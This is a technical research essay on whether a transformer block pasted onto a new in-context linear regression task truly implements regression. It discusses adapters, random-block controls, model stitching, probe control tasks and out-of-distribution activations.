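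One cause is a limit on the output. The network normalizes its last activation before the output map turns it into a prediction. This bounds the activation's length, so no prediction can exceed a fixed size. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024), an earlier study of more than 30 networks, showed this limit directly. With weights and inputs between −5 and 5, the largest possible label in training was 30. On the function 9x, the predictions leveled off near 30 and −30. Training on wider ranges raised the limit but made the networks less accurate on small values.

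The output limit is only one cause. In the later experiments, Naim and colleagues trained a network without the final normalization. It did very well on its training distribution, but its error still rose sharply as the weights grew. They also found that under a shift, attention can concentrate on a few examples, so the network gets less information from the rest of the prompt.

#### Do these failures rule out regression?

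In the 2024 paper, Naim and colleagues argue that the networks do not perform linear regression, because linear regression would have recovered a and b exactly from noise-free data at any scale. This argument refutes the claim that the networks contain an exact, general regression routine, but it is weaker evidence about how they compute predictions within their training range.

Hagiwara's hand-built network shows why. It is designed to compute the least-squares solution, but its division is accurate only while a constant built into the weights is large relative to the inputs and labels. With large enough labels, this network would also fail, even though it uses a closed-form regression method. A trained transformer could likewise contain an approximate regression algorithm that works over a limited range.

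Small shifts should do less harm. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves that the excess risk remains controlled if the distribution of test tasks is close to the one used in training. The table is consistent with this result, since doubling the range of the weights still left the error at only about 2 percent of the error from guessing zero.

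### How an adapter can hide a limited range

The pasted block comes from a similar network, so it may have similar limits. A pasting score might not reveal them, because training the adapter on the new task can bring the inputs back into the range the block can handle.

Suppose the new inputs are ten times larger and the weights ten times smaller, so the labels stay the same. Training a linear adapter can make the columns of its matrix W that multiply x ten times smaller. The block then receives the same activations as before and achieves the same risk, even if it would have failed on the larger inputs. In the same way, the adapter can undo any invertible linear change A in the inputs by building A⁻¹ into W, provided the weights change to keep the labels the same.

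Larger labels are harder for the adapter to compensate for. It can shrink the labels in the examples, but the frozen output map would then produce predictions on the smaller scale. Scaling the predictions back up may not be enough either. Naim and colleagues divided the labels in each prompt by their own scale and multiplied the prediction back afterward, but their transformers still failed under the shift.

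Some pasting experiments rescale the inputs. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) uses a block from Google's Gemma 4 31B on tasks that do not involve text. A fixed step adjusts each entry of a linear adapter's output to match the statistics that English prose produces in Gemma. This helps avoid activations the block never normally receives, but it makes a good score weak evidence that the block can handle unfamiliar scales.

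### Testing for a general regression routine

The experimenter can test the block's range by training the adapter on one distribution of problems, freezing both the adapter and the block so that the adapter can't learn to compensate, and then changing the problems.

**Shifted inputs.** A useful shift would make some input coordinates larger than others, because normalization inside the block might cancel a uniform change in scale. For example, the experimenter could triple half of the coordinates and divide their weights by three, which leaves the labels unchanged. Ridge regression with the original penalty would remain close to optimal at low noise, but the fixed-P estimate would fail because its weights for the tripled coordinates would be about nine times too large.

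**Other noise levels.** A block trained at noise 0.1 may have the matching ridge penalty, 0.01, built into its weights. At noise 0.5, the optimal penalty is 0.25. With 20-dimensional inputs of length 1, ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25 has a risk of about 0.65 after 20 examples. With a penalty of 0.01, its risk is about 1.4, which is worse than the 1.25 from guessing zero. A block that scores near 1.4 may therefore still be doing ridge regression with the old penalty. To check, the experimenter should also measure the squared difference between the block's predictions and those of ridge regression with each penalty.

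**Longer prompts.** Doubling the maximum prompt length from the original 40 examples to 80 lowers the optimal risk at noise 0.1 from about 0.02 to 0.013, and a general routine should improve accordingly. A failure to improve would be harder to interpret, because GPT-2-style networks usually learn a separate vector for each token position, and the vectors for positions beyond the original prompt length would be untrained.

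No one appears to have published any of these tests on a pasted regression block. Guo and colleagues' run at noise 0.5 does not count, because its block was trained at that noise level. The tests would need no further training after the original experiment.

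## Could the adapter or an untrained block explain the result?

A pasting score measures the frozen upper block and the trained adapter together, so a good score has two other possible explanations. The adapter might do the learning, or the upper block might succeed because of its size and general design, in which case an untrained block would do just as well. Guo and colleagues tested the first explanation by training a transformer layer like their adapter without the upper block, and it did no better than guessing zero. They did not publish a test of the second.

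### Why one attention layer fails alone

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent predicts the label of a new input x as

(η/n) Σⱼ yⱼ(xⱼ·x),

so each label has to multiply its own input. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and adds up the weighted contents. If xⱼ and yⱼ share a token, the head can use xⱼ·x as the weight and yⱼ as the content. One layer of linear attention is then enough for the gradient step, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). In Guo and colleagues' format, with xⱼ and yⱼ in separate tokens, the weight on the token that contains yⱼ cannot depend on xⱼ, and the token that contains xⱼ has no label to contribute.

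Suppose there are two one-dimensional examples with inputs 1 and −1. If w = 2, their labels are 2 and −2, and if w = −2, their labels are −2 and 2. Adding up any function of the inputs and any function of the labels gives the same total in both cases, so you can't recover the sign of w from the total.

*Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a single layer of softmax attention. The error stays above a fixed level no matter how many examples the prompt contains, and the best prediction is close to zero. With many examples, w and −w produce labels with the same distribution, and the layer cannot match the labels with their inputs. The theorem assumes a restricted form of attention weights, no embedding matrix and no information about position.

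Guo and colleagues call their argument heuristic, and it has a gap because it covers only attention, while a transformer layer also contains an MLP. Attention could average the inputs and the labels separately. Without noise, the average label equals w times the average input, and the MLP could in principle use this equation to learn about w. The gain would be small, because one equation provides only as much information as one example. In the pasting task at noise 0.1, it would lower the risk from 1.01 to about 0.96. Several heads that weighted the positions differently could supply several equations, but the MLP would then have to solve them.

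The measured risk of about 1.01 suggests that the layer learned none of this during training. The input format may have contributed, because the label occupies the same slot as the first entry of x and the layer can tell them apart only by position.

### Useless alone, essential in combination

Training the layer by itself tests whether it can do the whole regression, but not how much it contributes when eight more layers follow it.

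A second theorem by Xing and colleagues illustrates the difference. They take a first attention layer that simply averages all tokens up to the current one and adds the result to the current token. After this step, the token that held y₂ contains

(x₁ + x₂)/4 and y₁/4 + 5y₂/4.

Now x₂ and y₂ share a token, along with some of the first example. A second layer can multiply the two parts and add up the products over all tokens to get a prediction. Matched products such as y₂x₂ accumulate in the sum, while mismatched ones largely cancel. The second layer cannot work without the first, even though the first has no trained attention weights and would be useless alone.

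The guarantee is weak, since the error shrinks like the square root of d/log n for d dimensions and n examples. With d = 20, that ratio falls to 1 only after about 500 million examples. Trained networks do much better. With five-dimensional inputs and 30 examples per prompt, Xing and colleagues found that a two-layer network's error fell quickly with more examples, whereas a one-layer network failed. The two-layer network did almost as well when they fixed its first layer's attention at a plain average. When they added position information, the first layer learned to match each label with its own input, and accuracy improved.

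Von Oswald and colleagues found a similar division of labor when they trained two attention layers on separate x and y tokens. The network matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Shortly before its error dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each token came to depend strongly on the neighboring token while staying independent of the others. They interpret this as the first layer copying the neighboring token and the second taking a gradient step.

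If the adapter in the pasting experiment only joins each x to its y, Guo and colleagues' conclusion holds, because joining a pair adds no information about the other pairs. But the adapter could also pass on running averages over many examples, as in Xing and colleagues' construction. It would then partly combine the examples itself, and it would still fail when trained alone.

A restricted adapter could separate these cases. Each y token would attend only to itself and the x token before it, and each x token only to itself, so no vector reaching the upper block would contain information from more than one example. If the score stayed near the optimum, the upper block would be doing all the combining of information across examples. No one appears to have published such a test.

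### What the gaps between the adapters can tell

The two linear adapters already meet this restriction, so their better-than-trivial scores show that the frozen layers combine examples. The transformer layer's contribution is harder to determine.

The transformer layer may still have helped mainly by joining x to y properly, even though the copying adapter, which joins them by hand, gained only slightly over the plain linear one. The copying adapter applies the same matrix W to both kinds of token, so x lies along the same directions in both. The original network may have put the copied representation along different directions in the y tokens, in which case the copying adapter used the wrong ones.

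It could also have helped by changing the inputs nonlinearly. In the original training Φ(x) always had length 1, for example, and a linear map can't give vectors of different lengths the same length. Other possible reasons are access to position, about 150 times as many weights, and the ability to combine examples. The published comparison changes all of these at once. A finer series of adapters would separate some of them:

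| Adapter | Can it combine examples? | What a gain over the previous row would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with copying, one shared matrix | No | (starting point) |
| Linear with copying, separate matrices for x and y tokens | No | The block needs the copied input along other directions |
| Small MLP on each token, with copying | No | The block needs a nonlinear format |
| One full transformer layer | Yes | Position or combining examples matters |

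### How powerful can an adapter be?

An adapter with access to the whole prompt and unlimited power could make almost any block succeed. It could compute the ridge prediction itself, then output an activation that makes the block produce that number. This would work for any block that can produce every number in the relevant range when given the right activation.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In one of the paper's tasks, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and one then gives something to the other. If Kristi is the giver, a language model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. In the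 example, changing it from "second" to "first" changes the answer to "Kristi".

To find this variable in the network, the experimenter trains an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are supposed to hold the variable. An interchange intervention then takes four steps:

1. Run the network on two sentences and convert the activations at the chosen layer.
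2. Copy the coordinates for the variable from the second run into the first.
3. Convert the result back into an activation and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that match. A high score is usually taken to mean that the network implements the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues reached 100 percent on randomly initialized language models using nonlinear alignment maps of up to eight layers. The models were from the Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step, including before training. Simpler nonlinear maps also became sufficient as training went on, while linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully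 trained model.

Their theorem states that a suitable map exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables and leave at least one neuron free in each layer.
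- The network solves the task.

The theorem relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because the activations retain the whole input, an unrestricted map can determine what the algorithm would answer after a swap. It can then choose an activation that produces that answer, since every answer is reachable. The untrained Pythia models violate the last assumption, so the experiments cover a case that the theorem does not.

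The theorem also goes further than the experiments, since it does not establish whether training on limited data will find the map. The learned maps worked on new sentences but failed on names that had not appeared in training.

#### Where the comparison with adapters holds

An alignment map and an adapter both translate activations for a frozen network, and either can produce a good score by performing the computation that the network is supposed to perform. The adapter's task is easier because it only has to produce correct ordinary predictions, without any swaps.

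An alignment map acts on activations from the middle of a network, which may already contain information from the whole sentence. An adapter that handles each token separately, by contrast, receives at most one example at a time, so even a powerful one can't estimate w. Limiting the adapter's input is therefore a stronger safeguard than making the adapter linear.

The adapter's linearity still matters if it receives x and y together, as it does with copying. A nonlinear adapter could then compute yx and the pairwise products of x's entries, including their squares. In 20 dimensions these are 20 and 210 numbers, which fit in a 256-dimensional activation. Their averages over the examples are all that ridge regression needs from the data, so the upper block would only have to average them and solve for w.

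Even the average of yx goes a long way. With the best step size and inputs of length 1, a single gradient step has a risk of

σ² + 1 − n/(n + 19 + 20σ²).

At noise 0.1, one gradient step has a risk of 0.50 after 20 examples and 0.33 after 40, compared with optimal risks of about 0.1 and 0.02. A pasted block could score 0.33, well below the trivial 1.01, just by averaging products that the adapter supplied and multiplying the result by the new input. One gradient step is therefore a useful extra baseline for any score between trivial and optimal.

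### Lessons from control tasks for probes

Researchers who use probes faced this problem earlier, because a powerful probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what a network has learned. To check for this in part-of-speech probes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can solve this control task only by memorizing which word has which tag. They call the difference between the probe's scores on the real task and the control task its selectivity.

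On activations from the language network ELMo, the check separated probes that had looked equally good:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large MLP gained almost nothing on the real task but could memorize far more. Shrinking it removed some of that ability and barely reduced its performance on the real task. For the same reason, the smallest adapter that gives a good pasting score is preferable.

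Later papers criticized details of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controlled baselines but objects that each word always gets the same random tag, while a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for the control task is then a pure memorizer, so the control task differs from the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high score on the control task reflects the probe alone. One probe in the paper scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but other results in the paper pointed the opposite way.

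Random tags would be a poor control for pasting because they detect memorization, and memorization doesn't help in regression when every prompt has a new w. A control has to match the available shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation patch will succeed. Patches from earlier positions in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control for the layers in the main analysis.

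A suitable control for pasting would be a task that linear regression cannot solve, such as predicting (w·x)². If x and −x are equally likely, no linear rule can do better on this task than always predicting the average label. If a linear adapter and the upper block learned it as easily as the original task, the block would be a more general learner than hypothesized, and its score on linear regression would not be evidence of a specialized routine. If only a more powerful adapter succeeded, the adapter would probably be computing the products of input coordinates that the task requires.

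### What untrained transformers can do

Even a perfectly restricted adapter leaves the second explanation open, because its score can't show that the frozen layers acquired their ability in training.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) found that untrained layers can do a surprising amount. Zhong and Andreas froze two randomly initialized transformer layers and trained only the input embeddings, including position embeddings, and the output layer. They tested four tasks: adding two numbers modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the prompt, adding 10-digit numbers, and deciding whether parentheses balance. The table gives the median accuracy over 10 random initializations. The last column shows the results when the output layer was frozen too.

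| Task | Untrained, width 1,024 | Untrained, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Untrained, width 1,024, output frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 1.2% |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 100% |
| 10-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 100% |

The marker task most resembles in-context regression, because its pairs change from prompt to prompt. In the untrained network, one head in the first layer linked each value to its marker, and a head in the second layer linked the final marker to the right value. The trained embeddings therefore made random attention heads join neighboring tokens, a preparatory step that regression also needs.

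Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection. A wide random network computes many different functions, depending on which directions its inputs lie along. Training the embeddings moves the inputs into a low-dimensional subspace where the network happens to compute the desired function. In the modular addition task, for example, 10 directions accounted for 64 percent of the variance in the random network's first-layer activations, compared with 22 percent in a fully trained network. The 10 most variable neurons accounted for only 3 percent, so the computation was spread across many neurons. The evidence is less clear for the marker task, where the fully trained network's activations were more concentrated than the random network's.

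This explanation also accounts for why width matters, since a wider random network offers more subspaces to choose from. If it is right, tasks that need many dimensions should be harder for untrained networks, and they were. They had trouble imitating other random transformers, and their errors rose sharply as the imitated network's width grew from 12 to 32. At width 128, an untrained network also memorized only 4.5 percent of a list of random associations, while a fully trained one memorized 80.5 percent.

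#### Would an untrained block solve the pasting task?

Zhong and Andreas trained the output layer, while Guo and colleagues kept the original one frozen. With a frozen output layer, the network memorized 68 percent of the training pairs in modular addition but did not generalize. The other three tasks were unaffected. A frozen output layer may be less of an obstacle for a regression block, which has to output only one number, than for a task with 199 possible answers.

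The input side also differs. Zhong and Andreas could choose each token's vector independently, whereas a linear adapter must apply the same matrix to all inputs. A linear adapter therefore has much less freedom to find a useful subspace, though a transformer-layer adapter has more than a linear one.

Dimension probably matters most. Regression in 20 dimensions requires storing an input and an estimate of w, which takes at least 40 numbers, and the construction in Theorem 1 uses 70. The upper block has a width of 256, a quarter of the width in Zhong and Andreas's successful runs. Their imitation results suggest that an untrained block of this size would fall well short of the optimum. It might still do much better than guessing, since rough averaging is enough for that.

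In *Reservoir Transformers*, Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) placed frozen random layers between the trained layers of machine translation models. An eight-layer encoder scored 34.8 on a standard measure of translation quality with two such layers and 34.6 without them. Random feed-forward layers gave the best results for the training time, so Shen and colleagues concluded that attention should be learned. In-context regression depends on attention, so the control might well favor the trained block, though only an experiment can show by how much.

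### What a random-block control would show

The randomly initialized transformer block in Guo and colleagues' appendix is the adapter, which they then trained, so it is not a random-block control. Later work on a block cut from Gemma did include random-block comparisons.

For the original experiment, the control would repeat the pasting with eight untrained layers, the same adapters and the same amount of training. The result could differ by adapter:

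| Untrained block with a linear adapter | Untrained block with a transformer-layer adapter | What follows about the original result |
|---|---|---|
| Near trivial | Near trivial | The upper block's training was necessary for its scores |
| Near trivial | Near optimal | The near-optimal score is no evidence of learned regression, but the linear scores still count |
| As good as the trained block | Near optimal | None of the scores show that training created the ability |

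If the result were intermediate, the two blocks would need to be compared at each number of examples. If the untrained block had a risk of 0.33 after 40 examples and the trained block 0.03, averaging could explain the untrained block's score but not the trained block's. Finding the simplest adapter that works for each block would also help, because in Sutter and colleagues' experiments powerful maps worked at every stage of training, while the success of simpler maps depended much more on how far training had progressed.

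The experimenter has to treat the trained and untrained blocks alike. If the trained block keeps its frozen output map, the untrained one should have a frozen random map, or both should get a newly trained map. Results can vary between initializations, so several random blocks are better than one. The scale of the weights matters too. With GPT-2's usual starting weights and a width of 256, an untrained head attends almost evenly to all earlier tokens on typical inputs. Trained weights are usually larger, and a trained block might perform better partly for that reason. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would give a second control with the same scale but not the learned arrangement.

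Even if the trained block clearly outperformed the untrained one, training might have given it general skills, such as matching neighboring tokens and averaging over a prompt, rather than a regression routine. It would help to test a block from a transformer of the same size trained on a different in-context task, such as the marker task. It would also help to paste in upper blocks saved at different points in the original training. If scores improved only with blocks saved once the original network had begun to learn regression, the ability would be hard to attribute to the adapter or the architecture.

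## Does the block receive inputs like those it normally gets?

An adapter trained on task error can learn to produce any activations that lead the upper block to good predictions, even if they are unlike those the block received from its own lower block. A good score could therefore come from activations that never occur in the intact network. It would then show what the block can be made to do rather than what it normally does. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from model stitching, the method most similar to pasting.

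### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to find out whether two image networks had learned interchangeable activations. The experimenter takes the lower block K₁ of one trained network and the upper block U₂ of another, freezes both, and joins them with a small trained map T. For an input x, the stitched network computes

U₂(T(K₁(x))).

T is usually linear, with a constant term, and applies the same weights at every image position or token. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) developed the method further in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They measured a stitching penalty, the stitched network's error minus the error of the intact network that supplied U₂. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. Lower blocks trained on more data even improved the networks they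 were stitched into. Bansal and colleagues concluded that good networks tend to learn similar things internally.

Pasting computes U(E(prompt)), with no lower block, and also changes the task. Pasting and stitching therefore need different controls. Bansal and colleagues stitched in an untrained lower block to check that T could not perform the lower block's computation, whereas a pasting experiment needs an untrained upper block. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tried both controls with small image networks in *Model Stitching*. Accuracy was mostly low whichever half was untrained, except when that half had few layers.

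There are two common ways to train T. Task-error training minimizes the stitched network's error on the task. Direct matching ignores the task and minimizes the average distance

‖T(K₁(x)) − K₂(x)‖,

where K₂ is the lower block that U₂ originally had. Direct matching therefore gives U₂ activations as close as possible to its normal ones.

Guo and colleagues used task-error training. They could not have applied direct matching to the new task as it stood, because for each new input x the original lower block would produce the wrong target, an activation for Φ(x), while the new labels depend on x itself.

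### When a layer does not match itself

Experiments that stitched together layers at different depths raised the first doubts about task-error training. Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 image networks of 10 to 18 layers and stitched every block of each network into every block of the others. They found that an upper block could use activations from almost any layer at the same relative depth or later, although they had expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbors.

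One explanation was that the later layers still contained everything the upper block needed. Another, which they called the hacking hypothesis, was that T produced activations that differed from the expected ones but still led to the right answer. To test this, they compared maps trained on the task with maps trained to match the expected activations. The task-trained maps usually produced activations further from the expected ones, but the difference was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

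Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence. They trained 10 copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and 10 of ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The copies of each network differed only in their starting weights. Balogh and Jelasity then stitched each copy to itself, sending each layer's output to every possible position. This skips or repeats layers unless the output goes to its usual position, in which case the ideal T changes nothing.

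Any sensible measure of similarity should rate a layer as most similar to itself. A second test is whether the measure rates a layer as most similar to the corresponding layer in another copy. The table gives the share of layers that passed.

| How T was trained, and the measure | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, another copy | ViT-Ti, another copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
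| Task error, accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Choosing a layer at random | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task-error training, only 51 of the 80 ResNet layers and 29 of the 120 transformer layers were most similar to themselves. Task-error training started from the direct-matching map, which passes this test, so the training caused the failure. The results between copies of the transformer are weaker evidence about task-error training, because direct matching also did poorly there.

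The percentages may overstate the problem. Most stitched networks were very accurate even when the layers were far apart, so a tiny difference in accuracy could determine which layer ranked first. But near-ties between distant layers are also a problem, because the score then barely depends on which activations T started from.

#### Detecting unusual activations

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that T was producing activations outside the upper block's normal range. To check, they trained a separate detector for each layer. The detector is a network that learns to classify photographs from the layer's normal activations. Its ten output scores z₁ to z₁₀ give an energy,

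−log(exp z₁ + … + exp z₁₀).

The energy is about −10 if one score is 10 and the other nine are 0, and −2.3 if all ten are 0, so a confident classification has low energy. Further training on activations from unrelated images raised the energy of unfamiliar activations. The detectors never saw stitched activations in training, so they could not have learned to recognize stitching itself.

The test result is the probability that a random stitched activation has higher energy than a random normal one. At 0.5 the detector does no better than chance, and at 1 it separates the two completely. For task-trained maps, many values were close to 1. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. Some layers received unusual activations even when stitched to themselves, even though T started as the identity. With direct matching, high accuracy went together with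 normal activations and low accuracy with unusual ones.

This matters for pasting because T was only a linear map plus a constant. Guo and colleagues' linear adapters are about as simple, so being simple does not guarantee that they produce normal activations. But the evidence comes only from image classifiers, and Balogh and Jelasity say they do not know how far it generalizes.

### Stitching noise into a trained network

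Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, ran an experiment even closer to pasting, with no lower block and a new task. They generated a random vector for each class, added noise to it to make many samples, and trained T to send these samples into the upper part of a frozen image classifier. A classifier trained on handwritten digits assigned the samples to the right classes about as accurately as it classified digits.

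For a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labeled photographs, accuracy on the noise was below 5 percent when the noise entered before the first or second block of layers, 97 percent when it entered before the third, and 100 percent at later points. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs was 76 percent. Smith and colleagues attribute the high accuracy on noise to the clustering of the vectors, and accuracy fell when they spread the clusters out.

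A similar result for pasting would be a concern, but in-context regression rules out the simplest version of it. In the noise experiment, each cluster always has the same label, so T can learn which activation produces which answer. In regression, the right answer changes with w, so the frozen layers still have to combine the examples if the adapter handles each token separately. The noise experiment therefore casts doubt on the inference that the upper block processes the examples as it would in the intact network, but not on the finding that it can learn from them.

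Theory supports the same caution. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the error after stitching can be bounded using a measure of how similar two sets of activations are, so similar activations should stitch well. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that activations that stitch well need not be similar, because two networks can retain the same information about one task and differ in everything else they retain. They also show that a good stitch in one direction establishes only that the first network's activations contain what the second needs for that task. Comparing the two networks also requires a stitch in the other direction, which is impossible in a pasting experiment because there is no second lower block.

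### Do unusual activations have to be a problem?

An activation can be unusual in ways that do not affect the result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) separates harmless cases from "pernicious" ones. For example, if the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 is harmless, because W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same however large v is. In a pernicious case, the unusual activation switches on a pathway that normal inputs leave inactive, and the network reaches the expected answer through that pathway instead of its usual one.

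Distance from normal activations is a poor way to tell these cases apart. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Liu and Chen then replaced activations inside the models to change an answer, for example from "he" to "she", and switched the pathways off to see which successful changes had depended on them.

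On the pronoun task, two standard measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance at picking out successes that used a hidden pathway. They scored 0.21 to 0.46 across all four models, on the same scale as before, where 0.5 is chance. These successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the others.

Liu and Chen got better results from a test further along in the network. They forced each later neuron to stay within its range on normal inputs, then measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the score was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

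Training the intervention made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained one on a model that contained the more visible kinds of hidden pathway, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. Training an adapter on task error likewise rewards using such pathways when they reduce the error. It is less clear whether ordinary networks contain many of them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges, but about 30 percent did in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B.

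### Is direct matching the answer?

Direct matching has its own weaknesses. It treats all differences between activations alike, including those that later layers ignore, and it can leave small errors that later layers amplify. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that direct matching in large 24-layer vision transformers left only a tiny mismatch at the join, but the final activations still differed substantially, especially when the join was early. When they instead trained T to match the network's final activations, that difference shrank and accuracy improved.

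Mai and colleagues also found that training on task error can fail even when a good map exists. When they joined two models after layer 2, a map T trained only on task error reached 25.1 percent accuracy on an image-classification benchmark. The same kind of map reached 51.7 percent when they first trained it to match the final activations. With 10 frozen layers after the join instead of 22, accuracy was 62.3 percent without that first step and 68.0 percent with it. Guo and colleagues trained their adapters through eight frozen layers, so a similar training difficulty, rather than limits on the format the linear adapters could produce, could explain part of those adapters' shortfall.

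Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, call task-error training too forgiving and direct matching too strict. They propose an intermediate method that matches activations at the join and at every later layer up to the second-to-last. But they found that all these methods can overrate similarity. They trained one network on photographs in which a colored pixel revealed the class, then stitched its lower block into an ordinary classifier. Every method indicated high similarity in the deeper layers, although the two networks relied on different information.

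To fix this, they change the images used to train T. For each photograph, they start with random noise and adjust it until the lower block gives almost the same activation as for the photograph. They then train T to reproduce the second network's response to the adjusted noise. If the two networks ignore the same differences between images, the second network will respond to the noise much as it does to the photograph. Otherwise, T learns the wrong response. With this training, the similarity between the pixel-based network and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance level. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to confirm which method is right.

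Pasting cannot use this remedy directly, because it has no lower block that treats different inputs alike. The result does show that a match between activations on one set of inputs is little evidence of a match on inputs of another kind, such as those the block receives in pasting.

### How unusual were the pasted activations?

Guo and colleagues did not report how their adapters' outputs compared with the activations after layer 4, but their formulas imply that the linear adapters sent the upper block unusual activations.

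Apart from the division by length, the last step in computing Φ is a leaky ReLU, so the entries of Φ(x) are either positive or very slightly negative. The inputs of the pasted task are as likely to be negative as positive. The published linear adapter has no constant term, so it gives x and −x exactly opposite activations. The probes for Φ(x) have no constant term either, so their outputs for these two activations are also opposite. If one output is a valid value of Φ, any positive entries in the other are tiny. Judged by the probe outputs, at most one activation in each pair can therefore look normal.

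The values of Φ(x) are also much more alike than the pasted inputs. In a wide random network, one ReLU layer changes the cosine ρ between two vectors to

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/π.

Two unrelated inputs start with an average cosine of 0. After one, two and three layers, the formula gives about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60, and the leak in the ReLU barely changes these numbers. The formula is approximate with only 20 dimensions, but the values of Φ(x) in the pasted network probably had an average cosine of about 0.6. So the upper block learned regression on inputs that point in broadly similar directions, while the pasting experiment tested it on inputs spread across all directions.

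The linear adapters still did better than guessing, which suggests that the block's learning extends beyond its normal inputs. But the block could also be using a different method on these inputs, and the published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### A stricter pasting design

A stricter experiment would give the block the values of Φ(x) it was trained to use, in the format its lower block produced, and would train nothing on task error. No one appears to have published such a test. The one proposed here uses Guo and colleagues' network, with the same cut after layer 4.

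First, run original prompts through the lower block and record its output at every token. Then fit two linear maps to these outputs by least squares, one for each kind of token:

x token: activation ≈ AΦ(xᵢ) + bᵢ

y token: activation ≈ CΦ(xᵢ) + yᵢd + eᵢ

A and C are matrices with 256 rows and 20 columns, d is a vector, and bᵢ and eᵢ are separate constant vectors for each position in the prompt. This is direct matching, except that it uses the true values of Φ(x) instead of another network's activations. If the lower block has not yet copied Φ(x) to the y tokens, the fit will make C close to zero, so the experimenter does not have to guess the format.

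The next step is to freeze both maps, generate new prompts with new weight vectors, compute Φ(x) from its formula, and pass it through the maps. The upper block then predicts the labels with its original output map. Each mapped activation contains information from only one example, so it excludes any partial regression that the lower block might have done.

The experimenter also needs a new baseline, ridge regression on the same values of Φ(x) with the Bayes-optimal penalty. Because these values resemble one another, each example gives more information about the next label. At noise 0.1, one example lowers the optimal risk from 1.01 to about 0.65 or less if the average cosine between the values is 0.6, but only to 0.96 if the inputs point in every direction.

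The existing probe results do not show how well the maps would fit. A probe recovers the 20 numbers of Φ(x) from 256 activation entries, but these maps must reconstruct all 256 entries from Φ(x), the label and the position. The activations may also contain remnants of the raw input or results from earlier examples. The experimenter should therefore report how much of the variation in the activations the maps reproduce on prompts not used to fit them.

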